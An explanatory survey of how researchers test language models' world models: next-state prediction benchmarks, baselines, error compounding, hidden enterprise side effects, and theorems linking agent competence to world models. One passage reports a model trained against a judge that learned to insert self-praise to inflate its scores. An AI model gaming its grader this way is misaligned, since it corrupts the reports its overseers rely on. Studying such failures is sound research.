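GPT-6 Astra checked its own predictions in the maze game, but a tester can also give a model a state and an action and ask it to predict the next state. This method, called next-state prediction, tests knowledge of the rules separately from skill at planning, because the model doesn't have to find a good action. Like a quiz, it tests what a model can report.

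### What a tester can ask

Suppose the player in the three-room game is standing in the study with both keys, and the chest is still locked. A tester could ask about this moment in several ways:

| Type of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full next state | The player unlocks the chest with the brass key. What is now true? | The player is in the study with both keys, the note is in the kitchen, the chest is closed but unlocked, the apple is inside it, and so on |
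| Change only | What does that action change? | The chest is no longer locked |
| Precondition | Can the player unlock the chest with the iron key? | No, it doesn't match |
| Effect | Does unlocking the chest also open it? | No |
| Inverse | The chest was locked and is now unlocked. What did the player do? | Used the brass key on it |

The full version also tests whether the model knows what stays the same. Precondition and effect questions test the two halves of a rule separately. An agent that is wrong about a precondition tries an impossible action, which the environment usually rejects, but an agent that is wrong about an effect may continue with a false belief and get no warning.

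Many tests require the model to predict the next observation instead of the next state, and that observation can include facts the model has had no way to learn. For example, when the player first enters the kitchen, the game prints that a brass key and a note are there. A model that hasn't been shown the kitchen can't predict this text, however well it has learned the rules. The tester can reveal the hidden facts beforehand, ask only about things the model has already been shown, or accept any plausible answer. Published tests handle this differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

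### The no-change baseline

Most actions leave most of an environment unchanged, so a program that copies the current state can score well without knowing any rules. In the example, eight facts describe the state, and unlocking the chest changes one of them. Copying gets the other seven right, for a score of 87.5 percent. If the player tries the iron key, nothing changes and copying gets all eight right. Giving credit only for a completely correct state doesn't solve the problem, because copying would still score 70 percent on a test in which 70 percent of the actions change nothing. The tester has to give a separate score for the actions that change something, since copying never gets the complete state right for those.

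*Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the final grid from a starting grid and a list of events. After 16 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 98.0 percent of cells right, compared with 63.0 percent for the baseline of copying the starting grid. After 64 events, the figures were 81.6 and 51.0 percent. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini got 56.1 percent of cells right after 64 events, but copying got 50.6 percent on the same items, so very little of the model's score came from predicting what the events changed.

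A model can beat the baseline on average without knowing what each action does. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), a study of building ventilation, had GPT-5 predict a room's temperature and carbon dioxide level five minutes ahead. For both values, GPT-5's average error was smaller than that of a forecast of no change. Yet its accuracy at predicting whether a value would rise or fall ranged from 37.2 to 97.7 percent, depending on the control and the value.

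A model can also predict well without knowing the rules by continuing a trend. If a city in a strategy game has grown every turn, the model can guess that it will grow again. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests predictions in simulated worlds with several players, concludes that current models are competent at extending trends but weak at simulating causes. A tester can check which of these a model is doing by asking how the outcome would differ if somebody intervened.

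### Early tests with all the facts supplied

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 2,954 transitions from 31 short text games about science and common sense. The model received the complete current state of the game. For each type of action, the researchers sampled up to ten cases in which the action changed something and up to ten in which it didn't.

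They also separated the direct effect of an action from what the environment does next. Turning on a sink directly changes the sink, and the running water then fills a cup that is standing in it. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's predictions that were completely correct when the prompt included rules written by a person:

| | Something changes: full state | Something changes: change only | Nothing changes: full state | Nothing changes: change only |
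|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 77.1 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| What the environment then does | 38.6 | 22.2 | 73.8 | 92.3 |
| Both in one step | 59.9 | 51.6 | 63.5 | 73.9 |

A program that copied the starting state unchanged would score 0 in the first two columns and 100 in the last two. GPT-4 could clearly predict some effects of actions, but it made mistakes even when nothing should have changed. Asking it for only the change reduced these mistakes but made it worse at predicting real changes. When GPT-4 had to predict both steps at once, it often missed follow-on changes that it predicted correctly when asked about them alone.

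GPT-4 got 59.9 percent of the changing cases right in one step when the prompt included rules, and 54.1 percent when it didn't. Most of its correct answers therefore probably came from general knowledge of things like sinks and cups. Its errors were concentrated on properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

Four of the paper's authors tried the five games on which GPT-4 did worst and got 80 percent right. Because Wang and colleagues had chosen the items so that GPT-4 would get about half right, the comparison shows that people can solve them, but not how much better people are than GPT-4 in general.

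*RLVR-World* (2025) shows why predictions should be scored separately for actions that change something and actions that don't. It trained a model on correct examples, then used reinforcement learning on the same transitions to reward correct predictions. The reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 34.7 points when nothing changed but by only 8.9 points when something did. A single average would have greatly overstated how much the model had learned about the effects of actions.

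Other researchers ask narrower questions, taken from automated planning. *ACPBench* (2024) has seven types of question, including whether an action is possible in a given state and whether a sequence of actions achieves a goal. *ProRAC* (2025) reports GPT-4o's scores on the multiple-choice version in six planning domains. They average 93 percent for predicting the state that results from an action, 82 percent for judging whether an action is possible, and 57 percent for checking a whole plan. The scores for individual domains are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten questions of each type per domain. The gap between 93 and 82 may therefore be chance, but the drop to 57 is too large for that.

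A newer version, ACPBench-Hard, has 130 items for each of eight types. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses it to test open models as recent as Qwen3.8 27B. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) adds questions about ramifications, the indirect effects of an action. For example, carrying a box into another room also moves whatever is inside it.

### Predicting five text environments

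A model that predicts single steps well might stand in for the environment. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five text environments: TextWorld; ALFWorld, a household game; SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory; WebShop, a simulated shopping site; and StableToolBench, which contains calls to software tools and their replies.

They prompted seven commercial models with either no examples or three. They also fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of the four interactive environments, the training data came from 40,000 to 70,000 recorded GPT-4o runs. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the environment's next text and was right about whether the task had succeeded.

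| Percent exactly correct | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.09 | 13.06 | 9.20 | 46.12 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.13 | 49.44 | 44.27 | 65.90 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.73 | 56.83 | 17.70 | 58.80 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.04 | 73.08 | 49.12 | 56.65 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.87 | 98.60 | 70.60 | 79.05 | 48.90 |
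| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 99.71 | 98.64 | 70.45 | 77.24 | 49.25 |

Li and colleagues conclude that language models already know something about how such environments work, but need training on transitions to predict them reliably. The gap between prompted and fine-tuned models probably overstates how much the prompted models didn't know about the environments. Giving GPT-5 three examples nearly doubled its score in ALFWorld and almost quintupled it in TextWorld. GPT-5 probably didn't learn how cupboards and keys work from three examples, but it could easily have learned how these games phrase their replies. Fine-tuning on thousands of runs teaches the phrasing even better. The researchers call exact matching a conservative measure for TextWorld, where different sentences can describe the same state.

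The near-perfect scores also depend on information that an agent wouldn't have. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the predicting model received a full description of the starting state. In one printed example, the description includes a mug inside a closed cabinet, while the agent playing the game sees only the cabinet. The 99.87 percent therefore shows that a small model can apply the rules and keep track of changes when it knows where everything starts. In TextWorld, the model received no such description and had to guess what was in unseen rooms, which probably explains part of its lower score.

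To test longer sequences, Li and colleagues let agents play whole games in which the fine-tuned model supplied every observation. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio divides the success rate of the replays by the agent's ordinary success rate in the real environment. These are the averages over seven agents, with Qwen2.5-7B as the predictor:

| | Success in the real environment | Success in the predicted one | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
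|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.51% | 58.16% | 59.19% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.43% | 42.10% | 41.13% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.47% | 99.92% | 91.58% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.17% | 21.79% | 20.13% | 0.67 |

The averages hide some serious failures. GPT-4o-mini won every game in the predicted TextWorld, but only 69 percent of the same action sequences won the real game. In the other games, the predictor must have predicted that a failing action would work or that the agent had won when it hadn't. The ratio also compares totals rather than individual games, so an agent could get a ratio of 1 even if it succeeded at different tasks in the two versions.

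Li and colleagues suggest that weaker agents did worse because they took actions that rarely appeared in the GPT-4o runs used for training. When they trained a model on runs by four agents, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini in SciWorld rose from 0.49 to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. A predictor can therefore be accurate for sensible actions but unreliable for the mistakes it is most needed to catch.

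WebShop was harder because the predictor had to invent search results. With GPT-4o as the agent, starting from real search results raised the ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model could apparently predict how the shop worked well enough, but not which products it sold.

Predictions can still help an agent there, because a purchase ends the task and can't be undone. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout and buy only if the model predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.36 to 34.86 percent. They highlight this 5.5-point gain in the version published at the ACL conference in 2026. GPT-4-turbo gained 15.6 points with up to two checks, but only 7.9 with up to 50. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gained more than 4 points. With 200 test games, the standard error of a success rate near 50 percent is about 3.5 points, so these two models' gains could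 be due to chance.

### How errors add up

If each prediction is correct with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the probability of getting $n$ steps right in a row is $p^n$. This falls quickly:

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.77^{10} \approx 0.07.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in ALFWorld is 77 percent with three examples. Wang and colleagues calculate that GPT-4, with 59.9 percent accuracy per step, would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting ten steps in a row right. A model would need to be right about 99.8 percent of the time to have a 90 percent chance of getting 50 steps in a row right.

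The formula roughly holds in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026). A small model trained on maze runs got 98.09 percent of individual text passages right and 86.9 percent of whole runs with a depth of eight. If each run contained eight passages and errors were independent, the model would be expected to get 85.7 percent of whole runs right.

The steps are often not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than the formula suggests. Single-step tests give the model the true history before every question, but a model that predicts many steps must build on its own earlier answers. If it wrongly predicts that the iron key unlocked the chest, it will probably also get the next step wrong, when the player tries to open the chest. Accuracy on later steps then falls below $p$.

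Errors that cluster in a few difficult games have the opposite effect. Suppose a model is perfect in half the games and 98 percent accurate per step in the others. Its average accuracy is 99 percent, but it gets through 50 steps without an error in

$$\frac{1 + 0.98^{50}}{2} \approx 0.68$$

of the games, more than the 0.61 that the average suggests.

Some prediction errors also don't affect whether a plan works. Qwen2.5-7B was exactly right on 70.6 percent of TextWorld steps, which would give it only a 3 percent chance of getting ten in a row right. Yet about 92 percent of the action sequences that agents chose in games simulated by the model won the real games. Many of the errors must have been differences in wording, or in details that the task didn't depend on. The formula is therefore informative only if the accuracy figure counts only the errors that would make a plan fail.

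An agent that looks at the result of every action can correct its beliefs as it goes. The relevant length is then how many steps it plans without looking, which may be much smaller than the length of the task.

### Predicting the output of real tools

Text games are much simpler than the software that agents use at work. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) includes AgentWorldBench, a benchmark of 2,170 prediction questions in seven domains. The team recorded agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 working on nine established benchmarks. For each question, a model receives the recorded history up to some point and the agent's next action, and has to predict the environment's response.

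GPT-5.2 then marks the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality by comparing it with the real reply. The prediction must exactly match the reply on anything the history determines, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written. For things the model couldn't know, such as the exact version of an installed program, a plausible answer is enough. Times and process numbers only need the right format and range.

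| Domain | What the model predicts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP) | A tool's reply, such as a database record | 70.10 | 54.93 | 59.07 |
| Search | Search results and page contents | 37.26 | 35.14 | 30.21 |
| Terminal | What a command prints | 53.69 | 59.18 | 52.47 |
| Software engineering | The result of reading, editing or running code | 66.29 | 64.10 | 59.07 |
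| Android | The next screen, as structured text | 60.00 | 61.50 | 61.40 |
| Web | The next page, as structured text | 51.80 | 54.66 | 52.83 |
| Desktop | The next state of windows and apps | 68.58 | 66.62 | 66.92 |
| Average | | 58.25 | 56.59 | 54.57 |

These scores are average marks on a scale from 0 to 100, so 58 doesn't mean that 58 percent of the predictions were correct. If a mark of 1 out of 5 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 100, then 58 corresponds to an average mark of about 3.3. The low scores for search are weak evidence about whether models know the rules, because a model can know how a search engine works without knowing today's results. Overall, factual accuracy scored lowest of the five criteria.

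The Qwen team's model, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B-A17B, came first with 58.71, but its lead of 0.46 points over GPT-5.4 is too small to show that it predicts better. The team had trained it with rewards based on the same five criteria, so it may partly have learned what earns high marks. During training, it learned to add phrases praising its own output, which raised its marks until the team changed the scoring. Its gain of almost 4 points over the model it was built from is more convincing evidence of better prediction, although training on those criteria may have contributed to that too.

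The team also removed training turns in which the screen didn't change, because they would teach the model to copy the previous screen whatever the action was. This makes sense when the cause is a slow computer. But some clicks really do nothing, and a model that rarely sees such cases may predict changes that don't happen.

More recent tests address some of these limitations. *GlobeBench* (2026) records how far back in the history the necessary information lies and how much of the environment the action affects. This helps distinguish an agent that has forgotten the information from one that does not know the rule. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* runs GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentWorldBench and adds a test in which an agent works through a whole task in the predicted environment. The researchers then replay its actions in the real one.

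### Side effects that nobody reports

In business software, an action can have effects that never appear in the software's reply. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the workplace platform ServiceNow, where more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows run in the background.

In one example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to a user. A hidden workflow lowers the clearance level of any user who has more than three items. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which takes away equipment the user is no longer cleared to have. The agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded.

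The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent has to complete a job of about 13 steps while respecting a constraint, such as not giving equipment to someone without the necessary clearance. Gupta and colleagues ran these tasks with ordinary tool replies and again with a log of every relevant database change after each action:

| Model | Completed, tool replies | Completed without a violation, tool replies | Completed, with log | Completed without a violation, with log |
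|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With ordinary replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 50 tasks but broke a constraint in 14 of them. An ordinary task success rate would have counted all 16 as successes. The log helped every model, but even with it, Sonnet broke a constraint in about half of the tasks it completed, failing to use the evidence it had.

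In another 67 tasks, the model has to predict side effects directly. It receives one to five actions and lists the database changes that each one causes. A predicted change is correct only if the table, column, old value and new value all match. The score is the number of correct changes divided by the number of distinct changes across the predicted and actual lists. If an action causes four changes and the model predicts two, one of them correctly, there are five distinct changes and the score is 0.2.

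GPT-5.1 averaged 18 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22 percent. The models got the complete list right in 5.4 to 8.6 percent of cases. The task is hard partly because the lists are long. One log in the paper contains 88 changes in four tables.

The models didn't always do worse on longer sequences. None got the complete list right for a single action, but for sequences of four actions they got it right between 10 and 19 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models did badly on single actions because they weren't told the starting state. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since there were only 67 sequences split among five lengths.

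In the remaining 67 prediction tasks, models work backward from a given set of changes to the actions that caused them. They named the right tool about 80 percent of the time but got the whole action right, including its details, only 18 to 28 percent of the time. When they gave the wrong user identifier, they had usually written the username instead of the internal code. This mistake would make a real command fail, but it doesn't mean the model misunderstood what the command does.

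Gupta and colleagues call the overall result "dynamics blindness", which accurately describes how the agents performed, but the models had little chance to learn the hidden workflows. The prediction prompt included table descriptions, tool descriptions and some examples, but not the workflows' rules. Nobody could infer from general knowledge that a fourth piece of equipment lowers a user's clearance. By the standard of prerequisite checkpoints, many of the correct answers would have been "non-answerable". The results show that an agent can't safely assume it knows such a system, but they don't measure how well it could learn one.

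*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) compares ordinary prompting with two ways of giving the model more information: fine-tuning it on recorded transitions, and having an agent inspect the live system before predicting. Inspection has an obvious advantage when a company changes its workflows, because what the model learned from fine-tuning becomes outdated.

### Simulating an environment and acting in it

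A model trained to simulate an environment produces the environment's replies, while an agent chooses actions. Zhu points out that one language model can learn to do both from the same records, because each record alternates between actions and observations. But a good score on next-state prediction doesn't show that an agent makes such predictions before it acts.

The Qwen team also used its simulator to train a separate model as an agent. Practice in simulated environments raised that agent's score on Claw-Eval, a test of everyday computer tasks, from 65.4 to 69.7. Practice with a simulator that lacked the special training raised it only to 66.7. These results show that the simulator was useful for training, but not whether the agent had learned to predict the effects of its actions or had just picked up better habits.

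Learning to choose actions doesn't necessarily improve predictions either. In the ventilation study, researchers trained a small model by rewarding actions that led to good long-term results. Its predictions of what those actions would do did not consistently improve, and it could earn the reward without making any predictions.

Some researchers give the agent a separate world model to consult, so a log can show which predictions it asked for and what it did next. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* keeps the agent's language model fixed and varies what the agent can ask: whether an action would be valid, what the current state is, or both. A run ends after ten queries in a row, which is taken as a sign that the agent is lost. When a single model both predicts and chooses internally, a tester needs another way to tell whether its predictions influenced its choice.

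## Whether acting well requires a correct model

When one model both predicts and chooses, a tester may be able to ignore its predictions and infer what it knows from its choices. This works only if good choices depend on correct knowledge, and researchers have disagreed for decades about whether they do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps observing its surroundings can act intelligently without representing them internally.

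*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. Yet *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found networks that gave excellent directions through Manhattan even though their answers implied a street map quite unlike the real one. The two results are compatible because the networks were good at a much narrower range of goals than the proof requires. The practical question is which case an LLM agent resembles.

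### The theorem and its conditions

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition rule never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the complete state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent has to meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is its number of subgoals. In the three-room game, "eventually reach the kitchen, then eventually reach the study, then eventually hold the apple" has depth 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as fetching the apple or reading the note, and its depth is then the depth of the longest alternative.

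The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ has to reach it at least 60 percent of the time. The theorem, as stated, requires this of every goal up to some depth $n$. For such an agent, a tester can compute an estimate $\hat p$ of the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, using nothing but the agent's choices. The error is at most

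$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it keeps the same failure rate on very deep goals.

If an action always or never leads to a given state, $p(1-p)$ is zero and so is the error. Any agent that meets the conditions with a failure rate below 1 must therefore have such transitions exactly right. Most transitions in text games and file systems are like this. But the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it gives no guarantee for environments with irreversible actions, such as permanently jamming a lock or deleting the only copy of a file. Mistakes do the most harm in these environments.

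The guarantee is also weak for rare events. Suppose a lock jams once in a thousand turns, and the player can repair it. For an agent that is optimal up to depth 21, the error bound is about 0.01, ten times the probability of a jam. The agent could act as if the lock never jammed and still meet the theorem's conditions.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

In this procedure, the tester offers the agent two incompatible goals and watches which one it pursues. The ordinary three-room game has no randomness, so suppose that the chest's lock is worn and the brass key turns it only 70 percent of the time. The player can lock the chest again and try again. The tester doesn't tell the agent this probability, but the agent may have learned it from experience.

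The player starts in the hall, and the tester sets this goal for some number $k$: either walk west first and then succeed in *at most* $k$ of ten attempts at the lock, or walk east first and then succeed in *more than* $k$ of them. The direction of the first step has no effect on the lock and only commits the agent to one alternative. An optimal agent commits to the more likely one:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | First step |
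|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | East |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | East |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | West |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | West |

The agent switches direction at $k = 7$. The published algorithm subtracts one half from $k$ and divides by the number of attempts, giving an estimate of $(7 - 0.5)/10 = 0.65$. The true value is 0.70, and the theorem allows an error of 0.145. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at $k = 70$, the estimate is 0.695 and the allowed error is 0.046. The procedure uses only the agent's first step, so the tester never has to see the key turn.

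The switching point is less certain when the agent is imperfect. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. This holds at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, so the agent could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

Each attempt adds two subgoals, getting to the lock and seeing the result, and the first step adds one more. A goal with 10 attempts has a depth of 21, and one with 100 attempts has a depth of 201. For an outcome with probability 0.5, the general bound requires a depth of about 5,000 to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, even if the agent is optimal. The bound is pessimistic, because an optimal agent's switching point on a goal with n attempts reveals the probability to within about 1/n. But a precise estimate still requires an agent that can evaluate very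 long goals.

The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. To open the lock on the next move, an agent only needs to know which key is more likely to work. It would choose the brass key over the iron one whether their chances of working were 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal one-step agent put no limits on any single transition probability. In their proof, all actions have the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Longer goals reveal more about the probabilities because the agent has to compare the lock's behaviour with a number that the tester can vary.

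Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in random environments with 20 states and five actions. With goals of up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the depth to 600 lowered these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031, so most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the procedure worked well on average.

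However, the researchers had built each agent with an explicit model of its environment, which it used for planning. The experiment confirms that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one, which is what Brooks and his critics disagree about. The paper's only evidence on that question is the proof.

The proof also leaves open whether the agent plans with the world model that its policy encodes, as Richens and colleagues point out. A giant table listing the right move for every goal and history would also count as containing a world model. Of the three senses of "world model", the theorem concerns what an agent's choices rely on, and anything a tester could work out from those choices counts as the agent's knowledge.

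### Randomness, hidden states and other objections

LLM agents don't fit two of the assumptions, because they often make different choices given the same input and rarely see the complete state. Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, treats each pair of goals as a bet, and requires the agent to do well only on average over a chosen set of bets. Suppose the agent bets on whether an event will happen, and $d$ is the distance between the event's probability and one half. If the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible by a fraction $\delta$, the probability that it picks the wrong side is

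$$w = \delta\,\frac{1+2d}{4d}.$$

When an event has a probability of 0.9, an agent with a 5 percent shortfall bets on the less likely outcome 5.6 percent of the time. When the probability is 0.55, an agent with the same shortfall makes that mistake 27.5 percent of the time. Good performance therefore requires an agent to know which outcome is more likely when the probabilities differ clearly, but not when they are nearly equal.

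When part of the state is hidden, the agent's memory has to preserve the differences that change which action is right. Suppose the note names the brass key in half of the games and the iron key in the other half. A player who has read the note stands in front of the chest with both keys. The room looks the same in either game, but the right bets are opposite. An agent whose memory no longer contains the name of the key must bet the same way in both games and lose in one. Nayebi proves that any memory that merges such cases lowers the agent's performance by at least some minimum amount. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also shifts the question from what an agent's choices imply to what its memory has to retain.

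Simple bets can't show how confident an agent should be, because it would bet the same way whether the probability was 0.6 or 0.9. A tester can instead let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary those odds. This again requires many questions about the same event.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

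Cifuentes also proves the result for hidden states, but calls it "somewhat counterintuitive". It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to true states, which the agent can reach without knowing it. After the first step, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts, since the goals have no time limit. It only has to know the probability in question and the arithmetic for comparing the alternatives. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could act optimally without knowing the underlying environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. Users of LLM agents nearly always impose such a penalty, through limits on steps or cost.

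Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is uniformly competent. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal, deterministic agent that looks only at the current state will do worse on some sufficiently deep goal. The objection has limited force because Richens and colleagues require competence only up to a fixed depth, and their proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition. Lu and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover agents that use their history, as LLM agents do. The objection still matters in practice, because an agent can do well in most of an environment but badly in one part of it, which makes a guarantee based on its worst goal useless.

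Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition. With $m$ attempts and a failure rate below one half on those goals, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(m+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-2\delta} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

For the worn lock, with ten attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, this is 0.083, compared with 0.153 under the original theorem. The method needs the true probability as an input, so it can only check knowledge that the tester already has. This is not a problem in a test environment built from code. A certificate for the lock would not cover the rest of the game, but an agent that only has to fetch the apple may not need to know the rest.

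All these versions depend on which goals the tester chooses. The goals in the proofs are almost questions about probabilities, so naturally an agent needs to know the probabilities to choose well. Ordinary tasks such as booking a flight may not require such exact knowledge. Nayebi accepts this limit and notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

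### Testing for states with continuations

Vafa and colleagues study sequences of moves instead of goals. They train networks to continue the sequences and test whether the continuations fit a single consistent world. Their method applies to any environment that a finite automaton can describe, such as a street map in which intersections are states and directions are symbols.

The idea comes from a theorem John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. If no two states allow exactly the same continuations, then two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. A tester can therefore check whether a model treats two histories as leading to the same state without looking inside the model.

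A player starts in room 3 of a corridor of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. After "west", the player is in room 2. After "east, west", the player is back in room 3. The player can move east or west from either room, so a test of single moves can't show whether a model distinguishes them. A test of the continuation "west, west" can, because it is possible from room 3 but not from room 2.

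Vafa and colleagues use such continuations to test two abilities. Sequence compression is recognising that different histories lead to the same state. For example, "east, west" and "west, east" both end in room 3, so a model that allows "west, west" after only one of them has made a compression error. Sequence distinction is recognising that two histories lead to different states, as "west" and "east, west" do.

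To score distinction, they use the boundary between two states. This is the set of continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second, and that contain no shorter continuation with the same property at their start. Let $B$ be the true boundary and $\hat B$ the one that the model's answers imply. Let $D$ be all continuations that are truly valid only from the first state, and $\hat D$ those that the model accepts only after the first history. Then

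$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat D|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D|}{|\hat B|}.$$

For rooms 3 and 2, the only boundary continuation of up to two moves is "west, west". A model that accepts it after both histories has a recall of 0. A model that correctly accepts it only from room 3, but wrongly does the same for "east, east", has a recall of 1 and a precision of one half. For compression, the two states are the same, so the true boundary is empty. Precision is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 if it doesn't.

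These scores can be low even when almost every single move is valid. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using the state of the board, makes valid moves in more than 99 percent of states because columns are rarely full. Its recall is 0 for every pair of different states. A model can therefore be nearly perfect on single moves and have recovered almost none of the game, although a model that was perfect on them in every state would have recovered all of it.

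### A wrong map of Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues generated sequences of directions between the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of training routes followed the shortest path, another followed the shortest path after random changes to the street lengths, and a third wandered at random.

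The models did well on the usual measures. Nearly 100 percent of their predicted turns were legal, they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and probes appeared to recover the taxi's current position from their activations. But the compression and distinction tests showed that the models did not treat histories consistently. The reconstructed map that best fitted a model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

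The errors mattered once the taxi left its planned route. When Vafa and colleagues sometimes forced a model to take a different legal turn, it reached the destination far less often. Vafa told MIT News in 2024 that closing 1 percent of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. A model that had a correct map and tracked its position would have planned a new route.

The models received no feedback about their position, though, and had to work it out from the directions so far. Some failures may therefore come from losing track of the taxi after an unusual turn rather than from false beliefs about the streets. An agent that sees a street sign after every turn could avoid losing track of its position, but it could still have false beliefs about the streets.

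In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts well has also learned the principles behind its predictions. They trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted the planets' later positions accurately. They then trained it further on examples of the force acting on a planet. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newtonian mechanics, the forces it predicted should have followed Newton's law of gravity. Instead, the formula that best fitted them was wrong, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

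This is called an inductive-bias test, because it shows which kind of rule a network tends to adopt when it has only a few examples of a new task. The result is weaker evidence of ignorance than the taxi's detours, because predicting orbits doesn't require knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before anybody knew the law of gravity. But the result does suggest that a network's accuracy in predicting one quantity is a poor guide to how well it will handle a related one.

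### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Sequences from real use rarely include the situations that would expose a wrong rule, so a tester can search for those situations instead. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) do this for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if, after every legal sequence of moves, its next move is also legal. A model that has played any number of legal games may still be unsound, because a single illegal move is enough to prove it so.

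They trained 24 small transformers on lists of moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. Each model then played black against a program that made only legal moves. The program won, for the purposes of the test, if the model replied with an illegal move at any point in the game. The table shows how often this happened to models trained in the ordinary way on random legal games:

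| How white chose its moves | 500,000 training games | 2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legal move that the model itself found most likely | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% |
| A random legal move | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| The legal move that the model found least likely | 94.6% | 84.1% | 51.6% |
| The legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

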